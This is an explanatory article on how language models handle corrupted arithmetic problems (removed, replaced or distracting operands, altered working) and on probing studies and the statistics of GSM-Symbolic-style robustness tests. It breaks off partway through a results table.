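# How robust language models' arithmetic is to missing, replaced and distracting numbers

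## What is a corrupted operand, and what should a model do with one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It has no built-in calculator, so when it continues "52 − 17 =" with 35, it does the subtraction with the same network that it uses to continue a sentence. The numbers that an operation acts on, here 52 and 17, are its operands. A model that gets this subtraction right may still go wrong when someone removes an operand, changes its value or puts a third number beside the two. Researchers corrupt problems in these ways on purpose, then compare the model's answer with the answer that the corrupted problem calls for.

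Subtraction suits such tests better than addition, because the order of its operands matters. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, give this as one reason to study subtraction separately. A model that identifies both numbers but swaps them will still get 52 + 17 right, but it will answer 52 − 17 with −35 instead of 35.

The subtraction can also appear in a word problem: a shop has 52 apples and sells 17; how many are left? Before subtracting, the model has to assign each number to its role, 52 to the stock and 17 to the sale. Researchers call this operand binding. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) places it third of four steps, after recognising the type of problem and planning the operations, and before computing the answer. The distinction is useful even if models don't work in such separate stages,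 because choosing the wrong operation and using a wrong number in the right one can produce different answers.

### Four ways to corrupt 52 − 17

If 19 replaces 17, the correct answer changes from 35 to 33. The new problem is as complete as the old one, and a model that still answers 35 has not used the new number. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a collection of altered school word problems, distinguishes swapping in a number of the same length (16 becomes 20) from adding digits (16 becomes 1600) and from changing the type of number (2 becomes 2.5). The story in a word problem limits which replacements make sense. The expression 52 − 1700 has an answer, −1648, but a shop with 52 apples cannot sell 1700 of them.

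Deleting the 17 instead, so that the shop "sells some apples", leaves the problem without a single right answer, because anywhere from 0 to 51 apples could remain. The model should state that the problem does not determine the answer. The exception is a problem whose other parts fix the missing value. If a shop had 52 apples, sold some and has 35 left, it must have sold 17. A blank therefore makes a missing-operand test only when the rest of the problem doesn't fix its value, as in "52 − __ = ?" but not "52 − __ = 35". Li and colleagues keep the two cases apart, with one set of variations that turns a given number into the question and another that removes a necessary statement.

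*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to such problems into five kinds and assigns each a training reward. In the apple problem, asking how many apples the shop sold would earn 1.0, answering "52 − x, where x is the number sold" would earn 0.6, and a plain refusal would earn 0.3. "Assuming it sold 10, 42 are left" would earn −0.3, and a bare "42" would earn −1.0. The exact values reflect a preference, and the top of the scale is debatable because a model taking an exam has nobody to ask. The more important distinction is between answers that leave the quantity open, which earn positive rewards, and answers that fill it in, which earn negative ones.

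Researchers disagree about whether assuming a missing value is a fault. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, counts answers that make realistic assumptions about missing information among those that "address" a flawed problem. Tong and colleagues treat an assumption as a fault even when the model declares it. The disagreement matters less for the apple problem than for richer problems, where everyday knowledge can narrow down a missing quantity. Everyday knowledge doesn't make a shop likelier to sell 10 apples than 20, so any value the model assumes there is invented. The review also has a code for answers that hint at the flaw and then calculate anyway. A marker who looked only at the final number would miss the hint.

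A distractor is an extra number, added to a complete problem, that the model should ignore. For example, adding "9 of the remaining apples are small" before the question doesn't change the answer, 52 − 17 = 35, because small apples are still apples. An answer of 26 shows that the model also subtracted the 9 (52 − 17 − 9).

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) varies whether the inserted sentence stays on topic, whether its names overlap with those in the problem, and whether its number is of a similar size. A number counts as "in range" if it is within a factor of ten of some number in the original problem or its solution, so the 9 in the small apples example is in range, but 5,000 would not be. *DAGGER* (2026) ties its distractors to people, places and events already in the story, so that a solver cannot immediately dismiss them as irrelevant.

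Distractors also differ in how easily a model could rule them out and in whether using them changes the answer. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla version of the same scheme, adds a price and a discount to a question about bolts of fibre, and a model could rule these out by their units alone. The original *GSM-Plus* has an example in which a woman feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour gives her two eggs back. Unlike the extra number in the small apples example, these two cancel out, so a model that carries out both steps still gets the correct total. The distractor causes an error only if the model uses one of the numbers without the other, so accuracy on this kind of problem understates how often models use the extra numbers.

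Writing an irrelevant sentence is harder than it looks. "9 of the remaining apples are rotten, and the shop throws them away" differs from the distractor by only a few words, but it changes the correct answer to 26. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write their variations, some of its intended distractors also changed the answer. Human annotators revised 18.85% of the variations, for this and other faults.

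The last corruption changes a number in the model's own written working and leaves the question unchanged. It shows up only in a longer problem, such as one where the shop sells 17 of its 52 apples and then receives 20 more. The correct working is "52 − 17 = 35, 35 + 20 = 55". The experimenter changes the first 35 to 38, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model writes 58, it has used the planted number. It should instead recompute 35 from the 52 and 17 still in the question, and arrive at 55.

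A model should therefore use a replaced number if it is in the question, but reject it if it is in the working. The question is the only source for how many apples the shop sold, so if it gives 19, the correct answer is 33. A number in the working can be checked against the question.

A model that answers 55 may have noticed the error and corrected it, or it may never have relied on the written line, which would mean that part of its working had no effect on the answer. The experimenter also has to say exactly which number changed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separates the intermediate steps from an explicit closing statement such as "the answer is 55", because a model can follow the closing statement and ignore the steps. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) similarly distinguishes using the computation from copying the last number before the answer.

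### What a wrong answer gives away

Accuracy counts right answers, and for corrupted problems that is too coarse. Take the shop with 52 apples, 17 sold and 9 small ones among the rest. The plausible wrong answers come from quite different mistakes:

| Answer | Calculation that produces it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 52 − 17 | none |
| 26 | 52 − 17 − 9 | an extra step that subtracts the distractor |
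| 44 | 52 − 17 + 9 | an extra step that adds the distractor |
| 43 | 52 − 9 | the distractor in the role of the sale |
| −35 | 17 − 52 | the right operands in the wrong order |
| 69 | 52 + 17 | the right operands, the wrong operation |
| 45 | 52 − 17 without the borrow | the right operands and operation, faulty arithmetic |

The last six rows count the same in an accuracy score, but only three of them involve the distractor. An answer of 26 means the model planned an extra step, while 43 means it used the wrong number in a necessary step. For the replaced operand, an answer of 35 suggests that the model saw the original problem during training and is repeating its solution, because 35 depends on the number 17, which no longer appears in the problem.

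One answer proves little, because a model could have reached it another way. 26 is also half of 52, and 35 could be a slip, since it is only two away from 33. Experimenters therefore use many problems with varied numbers, which makes coincidences rare, and check how often the "distractor" answer appears when the distractor is absent. They should also avoid values that a model might produce anyway. For example, 45 would be a poor choice for the altered working, because forgetting a borrow also gives 45.

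It helps to score each problem together with its corrupted version, because a model with 80% accuracy on both versions may fail different problems in each. Li and colleagues therefore report how many pairs a model solves in both versions, along with the relative drop in accuracy.

### Testing from outside, locating from inside

The tests so far change the text and check the model's answer, without looking at its internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the behavioural approach in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks. They point out that good answers on a finite set of tests do not establish what mechanism produced them.

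Researchers also corrupt operands to find that mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) use a method called activation patching. They run a model on two questions that differ only in their operands, copy internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average.

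A behavioural test is interesting where the model fails, but for patching the model should solve both the original and the edited problem, since a researcher can't find where it computes 52 − 17 = 35 if it doesn't reach 35. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, therefore patch only between problems that their models solve. Their "corrupted" prompt is simply the "clean" sum with a different first operand, and nothing in it is missing or misleading.

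### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model reads text as tokens rather than characters, and tokenizers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear pattern. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, while Qwen and Gemma models use one token per digit. The tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, with boundaries that do not match the thousands and millions.

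How a model splits numbers into tokens affects what a corruption does. Changing 17 to 19 replaces one whole token in Llama 3, but in Qwen the 1 stays and only the second digit changes. In Qwen, changing 17 to 9 would remove a token and shift everything after it by one place, making it harder to compare two runs position by position. Llama 3 produces the answer, 35, in a single prediction, whereas Qwen first predicts 3 and then 5. Since 35 and 33 both begin with 3, Qwen's first predicted digit cannot show whether the model has used the 17 or the 19. It can show whether the model has used the distractor, because that would give 26, which begins with 2.

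Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers (a few dozen in the models that appear here). Every layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. For position *i* and layer *l*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the contribution of the attention heads and *m* that of the MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions: each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings over a mixture of what it finds there. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what has already arrived. Because attention in these models only looks back, the vectors at "52" and "17" are identical whether or not a sentence about small apples follows. A distractor that comes after the operands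 can do its damage only at later positions.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which in "52 − 17 =" is the equals sign. This is called the answer position when the next token is the answer or its first digit. Under direct prompting, the model must answer immediately, so it has to compute the first token of the answer in one pass through its layers. In a chain of thought, it writes out its working first, and later predictions can use every number it has written. Altering an intermediate result therefore makes sense only with a chain of thought, and a weakness in one mode may not appear in the other.

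To find out what a vector contains, researchers often train a probe. They run the model on many subtractions, record the residual stream at the equals sign after some layer, and fit a simple classifier to predict one fact from that vector, such as whether the result is negative. If the classifier does well on new problems, the vector contains that information in a form a simple classifier can read.

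Recovering information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which probes recovered properties that the model's task did not require. Finding out whether the model uses the information takes an intervention such as patching or ablation. A probe with enough capacity might also read the two operands from the vector and add them itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, checked for this in Gemma 2 2B under direct prompting with three-digit additions. Their probes could read the operands by layer 5 but could read the correct first digit of the result only in much later layers, which is evidence against the probes doing the addition. It does not quite rule this out, since a small classifier trained on a few hundred examples may be able to read digits but be too weak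 to add them.

A probe can also miss information that is present. In the same experiments, a linear probe, which looks for a quantity that increases along a straight line, recovered almost nothing. A probe that arranged the ten digits around a circle read them from the same vectors with about 92% accuracy in the last layers.

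## How well do language models subtract when the operands are intact?

To judge a corruption's effect, researchers need to know how often the model solves the original problem. For subtraction, that depends mostly on which operand is larger and whether the model was trained to follow instructions. Several open models answer 8 − 3 correctly almost every time and 3 − 8 almost never, while instruction-tuned versions of the same models get nearly all such problems right.

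### What subtraction demands beyond addition

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, break subtraction into steps that a model could carry out from left to right. If *D* is a digit of the first number and *D′* the digit below it, each column *n* needs two values:

$$MD_n = (D_n - D'_n) \bmod 10, \qquad MB_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n < D'_n \\ 0 & \text{if } D_n > D'_n \\ U & \text{if } D_n = D'_n \end{cases}$$

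*MD* is the answer digit before any borrowing from that column. *MB* records whether the column has to borrow from its left neighbour. *U*, for uncertain, marks a column with two equal digits, which needs no borrow of its own but passes one on if the column to its right borrows. In 524 − 123 the last column doesn't borrow, and the answer is 401. In 524 − 125 it does, the middle column passes the borrow on, and the answer is 399. Changing the last digit of an operand has changed the first digit of the answer. This is easy for a person working on paper from the right, but a language model writes the first digit first, so it has to resolve the whole chain of borrows before it writes anything.

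Carries make addition difficult in the same way that borrows make subtraction difficult, but the sum of two positive numbers is always positive. A difference is negative if the leftmost column needs a borrow. In 325 − 329, the first two digits match, so the sign depends on the last digits, 5 and 9. Because the answer is negative, its digits come from subtracting the first number from the second, 329 − 325 = 4, which gives −4. A model therefore has to compare the operands before it writes the first character, and every later character depends on that comparison.

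Small transformers can learn to add and subtract accurately. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 of them from scratch on addition, subtraction or both, and counted a model as accurate if it made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. Of the 29 that passed, 27 had learned addition alone or both operations together. Most models trained on subtraction alone failed. Because these networks were trained only on arithmetic, they show what the architecture can do, but a model trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

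### Eight pretrained models on untouched subtractions

Jobanputra and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. Pretrained models have learned to continue text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The prompts used five formats, from a bare equation to a worded instruction. All used direct prompting, which means they ended where the answer should begin.

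The operands were numbers that each model's tokenizer keeps as a single token, which are 0 to 999 for Llama and OLMo but only 0 to 9 for Qwen and Gemma. Excluding pairs with *a* = *b* leaves 90 operand pairs for Qwen and Gemma, half with *a* > *b* and half with *a* < *b*. Each pair appears in all five formats, so the 450 samples contain only 90 different subtractions. One-digit subtractions never need a borrow, so for these two families the test covers only operand order and sign. Llama and OLMo each answered 2,000 subtractions.

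Qwen3-8B scored almost 100% on addition but about 57% on subtraction, and OLMo-2-32B fell from above 99% to about 56%. These subtraction scores are just above half because nearly all the models did well when the answer was positive, but accuracy collapsed when it was negative, to below 5% for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. (The published figures for Qwen3-8B have a small mismatch, as its scores on positive and negative answers average closer to 52% than 57%.) Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B did poorly even on addition. Scores were lower on longer numbers, which the tokenizers split into several tokens, but the gap between positive and negative answers was the same.

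To check whether the form *a* − *b* caused the errors, the same team rewrote the problems as −*b* + *a*, so that 3 − 8 became −8 + 3. The pattern didn't change, and they concluded that the models have trouble producing any negative answer, however the problem is written. The control also weakens another explanation, that the models could be following everyday usage. The printed templates call the operation "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 8 is 5. That explanation fits −8 + 3 much less well, because it is a sum.

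Jobanputra and colleagues then scored the answers again, ignoring the minus sign. The table gives their results for *a* < *b*, in per cent.

| Model | No examples | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
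| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, a missing minus sign accounts for about 95% of the OLMo-2 errors and between a fifth and a half of the errors in the other six models. Gemma-2-9B gets the magnitude right in 24.9% of cases, which is not much better than the 20% a model would get by always answering 1, since nine of the 45 pairs differ by 1, such as 3 and 4.

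With five solved examples in the prompt, every model gets the magnitude right about nine times out of ten, but most still leave out the sign. The examples evidently fix something other than the sign, perhaps just the model's grasp of the task. OLMo-2 therefore gets the magnitude right but drops the minus sign with or without examples, while the other families do so mainly when the prompt contains examples.

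Examples in the prompt improve sign accuracy unevenly and sometimes reduce it. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rises from 8.1% to 31.5% with five examples. Qwen3-14B, the only pretrained model that got most signs right without examples, falls to 55.1% with five and 15.1% with ten. Examples with mostly positive answers could cause such a fall by leading the model to omit the sign.

This habit matters for the corruption tests. A model that never writes a minus sign is in effect computing |*a* − *b*|, which is the same in either order. It will answer 52 − 17 with 35 even if it has swapped the operands, because it leaves the minus sign off −35. A high score on subtractions with positive answers is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model has identified which number to subtract from which.

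The instruction-tuned versions score far higher, at 88% to 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues speculate that the extra training data made the difference, but they could check this only for OLMo-2, whose instruction data do contain subtractions with *a* < *b*. The token limits also differed. The pretrained models could write at most 20 tokens, while the instruction-tuned ones could write 500, which is plenty for working through a three-digit subtraction. Some of the improvement may come from the higher limit, so these scores don't establish how well instruction-tuned models subtract under strict direct prompting.

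### Is the missing sign present inside the model?

Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final-layer activations of three of the pretrained models to predict whether the answer should be negative. The probes were right in 100% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers interpret this as a disconnect between representation and output, in which the model works out that 3 − 8 is negative but fails to write the sign. A review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), calls the same error "sign blindness" and classes it as a procedural failure, meaning that the model has not properly learned the algorithm, which would put the fault in the subtraction itself rather than in the output.

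The probe results cannot decide between them, because the sign is a fact that a linear probe could easily work out for itself. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that simple linear probes can read the values of the operands from a model's activations (its own subtraction problems all had *a* > *b*, so it never tested negative answers). If both values are readable in this way, a probe can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, which yields

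$$w^\top h \approx \alpha\,(a - b), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and check whether the result is below zero. Such a probe would be nearly perfect even if the model had never compared the two numbers.

The small number of operand pairs is a lesser worry. With 90 pairs in five formats, the same pair may appear in both the training and test data, so a probe could have memorised it. This could inflate the two scores of 100%, but it matters much less for Llama or for the tests with longer numbers, where the probes still scored above 99%.

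The wrong answers are better evidence. A model that answers 17 − 52 with 35 has to take the smaller number from the larger, or do something equivalent, because subtracting column by column in the order given and ignoring the final borrow would produce 65. OLMo-2-32B gets the magnitude right in 96.6% of cases with numbers up to 999, so it must be using the relative size of the operands to choose its digits. That supports the first account, at least for OLMo-2, which was not among the probed models. The support is incomplete, because a model could compute |*a* − *b*| without keeping track of which number was larger.

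Scoring only the printed answer also hides how close a model came to the correct one. The model must write the sign first, and Jobanputra and colleagues always took the most probable token. On 3 − 8, a model that gives the minus sign a probability of 45% and the digit 5 a probability of 50% scores zero, the same as a model that gives the minus sign no chance. Comparing the minus sign's probability on 3 − 8 and on 8 − 3 would show how much information about the sign reaches the output, without needing a probe.

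A direct test of whether the model uses what the probe reads would be to push the activations along the probe's "negative" direction and see whether a minus sign appears. Jobanputra and colleagues did not try this, but Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried the equivalent for carries in addition. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at several stages of its training, with the model writing out its working. Linear probes could read the carry into each column. Dalton then tried to change the carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, using problems in which the change should alter only one digit of the answer.

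None of the three methods reliably controlled the carry. Steering the activations along the probe's direction failed. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs at an early stage of training and 12.5% in the finished model. Activation patching never produced it. Dalton cautions that these failures don't show that the model ignores the carry, which may be spread over many places or stored in a form that these methods miss. Still, researchers can infer little from a probe's success about what will happen when they change what it reads. The same caution applies to the sign.

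### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

A model can also get a digit wrong while its activations contain information about the right one. Sun and colleagues looked for this in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit additions wrong, and nearly all of these mistakes affected the first digit, so the team assembled 800 problems balanced between right and wrong answers.

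In the late layers, both sets of probes were more than 90% accurate, even though the two digits differ in half the problems. The same vector can evidently contain traces of both the model's answer and the correct one. Probes trained on a mixture of 800 additions and 800 subtractions did about as well, as did probes on additions by Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the result than that the model has the right answer and writes another. On this account, the probe learns to clean up the information, while the model's own output stage sometimes fails to. Their test of the probe for correcting errors fits this explanation. They used a probe to flag errors in the model's written solutions to word problems, then prompted the model to redo the flagged step. Of 178 steps that were actually wrong,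 the best prompt wording corrected 11.8%, about 21. A probe could detect most of the errors, but the model mostly repeated them or made new ones.

The detector's accuracy of over 90% also comes from a set in which half the answers are wrong. On ordinary three-digit additions, only about one answer in a hundred is wrong, so a detector that is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers would flag roughly ten correct answers for every error it caught.

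### Frontier models without written working

The evidence so far comes from open models. Outsiders can see only the answers from large commercial models, and can't always tell how much hidden reasoning preceded them. The two studies below tested models released in 2025, so they don't establish how well the frontier models of 2026 can subtract without intermediate steps.

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. They counted addition and subtraction as one task, and the models did very well on it both with long reasoning and with little or none. The second setting did not always eliminate reasoning. The team also could not rule out that the commercial models used a calculator despite instructions not to, so they treat those models' scores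 as upper bounds. In multiplication and division, the models did well only when they wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning for a single calculation.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer. This rules out visible working, but a reasoning model could still work in hidden text first. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two faults explained 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. In one of them, the model shifts one operand sideways and so adds digits from different columns. GPT-5 mostly made this mistake, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which its tokenizer splits into equal groups.

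The other fault is a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors behave roughly like independent coin tosses. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, it solves a problem with *n* of them with probability

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

A 75-digit addition has about 15 such columns, so a failure rate of 1% per column would make about one answer in seven wrong. A column that adds up to 9 is also the uncertain case in the scheme of Quirke and colleagues, because its carry depends on the columns to its right. In subtraction, the uncertain columns are those with two equal digits, like the middle one in 524 − 125. Bie and colleagues tested only addition, so it is still unknown whether frontier models also make errors in those columns.

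## Does accuracy hold when only the operand values change?

A model that can solve 52 − 17 should usually be able to solve 52 − 19 too. To test this on word problems, researchers use templates to generate many versions of each problem that differ only in their numbers. If accuracy is lower on the new versions, the model may have memorised the originals during training, or the new numbers may be harder to calculate with. A drop of a few points can also be due to chance. Most of the debate over these tests is about how to distinguish these three explanations.

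### From one problem to fifty

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made their templates from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

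The template replaces "Sophie" and "nephew" with blanks and the numbers with variables. Each variable has a range, which here is 5 to 100 for each of the three known kinds of toy and 85 to 200 for the balls. A condition requires the parts to add up to the total. A program draws values that satisfy the condition, inserts them into the story and calculates the new answer with the same formula. The team reviewed ten samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

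The study used 100 templates and generated 50 variants from each, which gives 5,000 questions, or 50 sets of 100. It tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for a chain of thought, so the results don't cover direct prompting.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are dated. Many of the smaller models scored several percentage points lower on the variants than on the 100 original questions, while GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). But the variants in the main set change names as well as numbers. A side experiment with six models tests the two changes separately, and its "numbers only" column is the most direct test of a replaced operand. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

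| Model | Originals | Names only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Changing only the numbers lowered these models' accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and changing both the numbers and the names lowered it by 5.2. Changing only the names did not lower it. If both sets of problems with new numbers draw them from the same ranges, the size of the numbers can't explain why accuracy falls further when the names change too. Memorisation might explain it, if a model can still recognise a problem from its names after the numbers have changed.

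Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training instead of reasoning logically. They based this hypothesis partly on GSM-NoOp, a companion test with distractors.

### How much variation should chance produce?

Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, because every set requires the same steps. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), a November 2024 critique of the preprint, replied that chance would produce such a spread, because a model that sometimes makes arithmetic errors will make them on different questions in different sets.

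If a model solves variants of template *t* with probability *p<sub>t</sub>*, and its slips are independent, the number of correct answers in a set of *N* questions has variance

$$\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = N\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2.$$

For *N* = 100 and an average of 79.1%, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 questions. The second term makes it smaller, because some templates are easy for the model and others are hard. The published figure for Gemma2-9b-it is 3.0. The scores therefore vary a little less than they would if the model had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, and the variation is not evidence against the model's reasoning.

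The drop is harder to judge. Gemma2-9b-it's 87% on the originals comes from only 100 questions, and its 95% confidence interval, about 79% to 92%, barely includes the 79.1% on the variants. The conference version of the GSM-Symbolic paper reports p-values below 0.001 for seven of the nine models it shows, but its significance tests treat the score on the originals as exact, even though that score is the main source of uncertainty.

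The ICLR Blogposts analysis used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in the accuracy on both the original questions and the variants. It found only three of the 25 models significantly worse on the variants and one significantly better. Pooling seven models chosen to be roughly independent gave weak evidence of a general drop. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

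Two of the four individual results look unreliable. For each of five models, GSM-Symbolic's results table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions identical scores and standard deviations on the variants, which suggests a copying error. The two largest changes in the table come from these duplicated scores, a fall from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b and a rise from 61.0% to 74.6% for Llama3-8b. In a later replication, Gemma-7b stayed at 48% and Llama-3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

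### Why the test should be paired

Fisher's test compares the two scores as if they came from unrelated questions, ignoring which variant belongs to which original. The ICLR Blogposts analysis could not use this pairing because question-level results weren't available.

Suppose a model solves 450 of 500 original problems and 432 of their variants, one variant per problem, and the pairs come out like this:

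| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 420 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 38 |

An unpaired comparison tests whether 90.0% and 86.4% could be samples from the same underlying rate. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.0 points, which gives *z* ≈ 1.8 and p ≈ 0.08, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

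McNemar's test looks only at the 42 problems whose outcome changed. If new numbers made no difference, a problem would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the 42 changes should split about evenly. They split 30 to 12, and the test statistic is

$$\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7,$$

with p ≈ 0.006. The data are the same, but the evidence is now fairly strong. The unpaired test was weaker because it counted the differences in difficulty between problems as noise, although both versions of a problem share them.

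Even with pairing, 100 problems are too few to detect a difference of this size reliably. At the same rates, about 6 would be lost and 2.4 gained, and the statistic would be only 1.5 (p ≈ 0.2). GSM-Symbolic has 100 originals. Its 50 variants per template give a precise estimate of accuracy on the variants, but they don't increase the number of originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and applied a method that extends the idea of pairing to many variants per problem. Their mixed-effects model estimates

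$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t,$$

where *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and *u<sub>t</sub>* is the difficulty of template *t*. The coefficient β₁ then measures the effect of being a variant after the difficulty of each template has dropped out. To get p-values, they refitted the model on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about language models in general was premature.

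That is fair, but their results don't show that the other models were unaffected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20, and a test with 100 originals will often miss a drop of that size. The 19 drops aren't independent evidence, though, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to contain easier numbers than the variants, every model's accuracy will drop.

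### Are the new numbers simply harder?

There is good reason to think the templates produce larger numbers than the original questions. In their ICLR Blogposts analysis, Długosz and colleagues noticed that the toy template can't produce the problem it came from. It draws the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, but in the original problem Sophie's tube held 14 balls and her total was 62. They then compared all the integers in the original and templated questions and found a clear shift towards larger values. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the overall range of values.

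Larger numbers can lower accuracy even if a model sets up every calculation correctly. To estimate this effect, the ICLR Blogposts team measured two models' accuracy on plain additions of different lengths and applied the results to the toy problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three operations right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini probably understates its arithmetic accuracy, because a model that got small sums wrong this often would have trouble reaching 88% on the originals. The estimate also covers only one template.

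Długosz and colleagues tested the explanation across all 100 templates. They gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its integers:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n.$$

Each extra digit in a problem's numbers adds about 1 to its load. Sophie's problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1. One of its variants, with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, has a load of 7.4. For Phi-2, each additional unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so an increase of this size would cut the odds by almost half.

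Adding γ to the mixed-effects model separates the effect of larger numbers from the effect of other differences between a variant and its original. The table shows the eight language models with a significant drop in accuracy. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant as on its original, and an asterisk marks a ratio that is no longer significant.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number load |
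|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59* |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49* |
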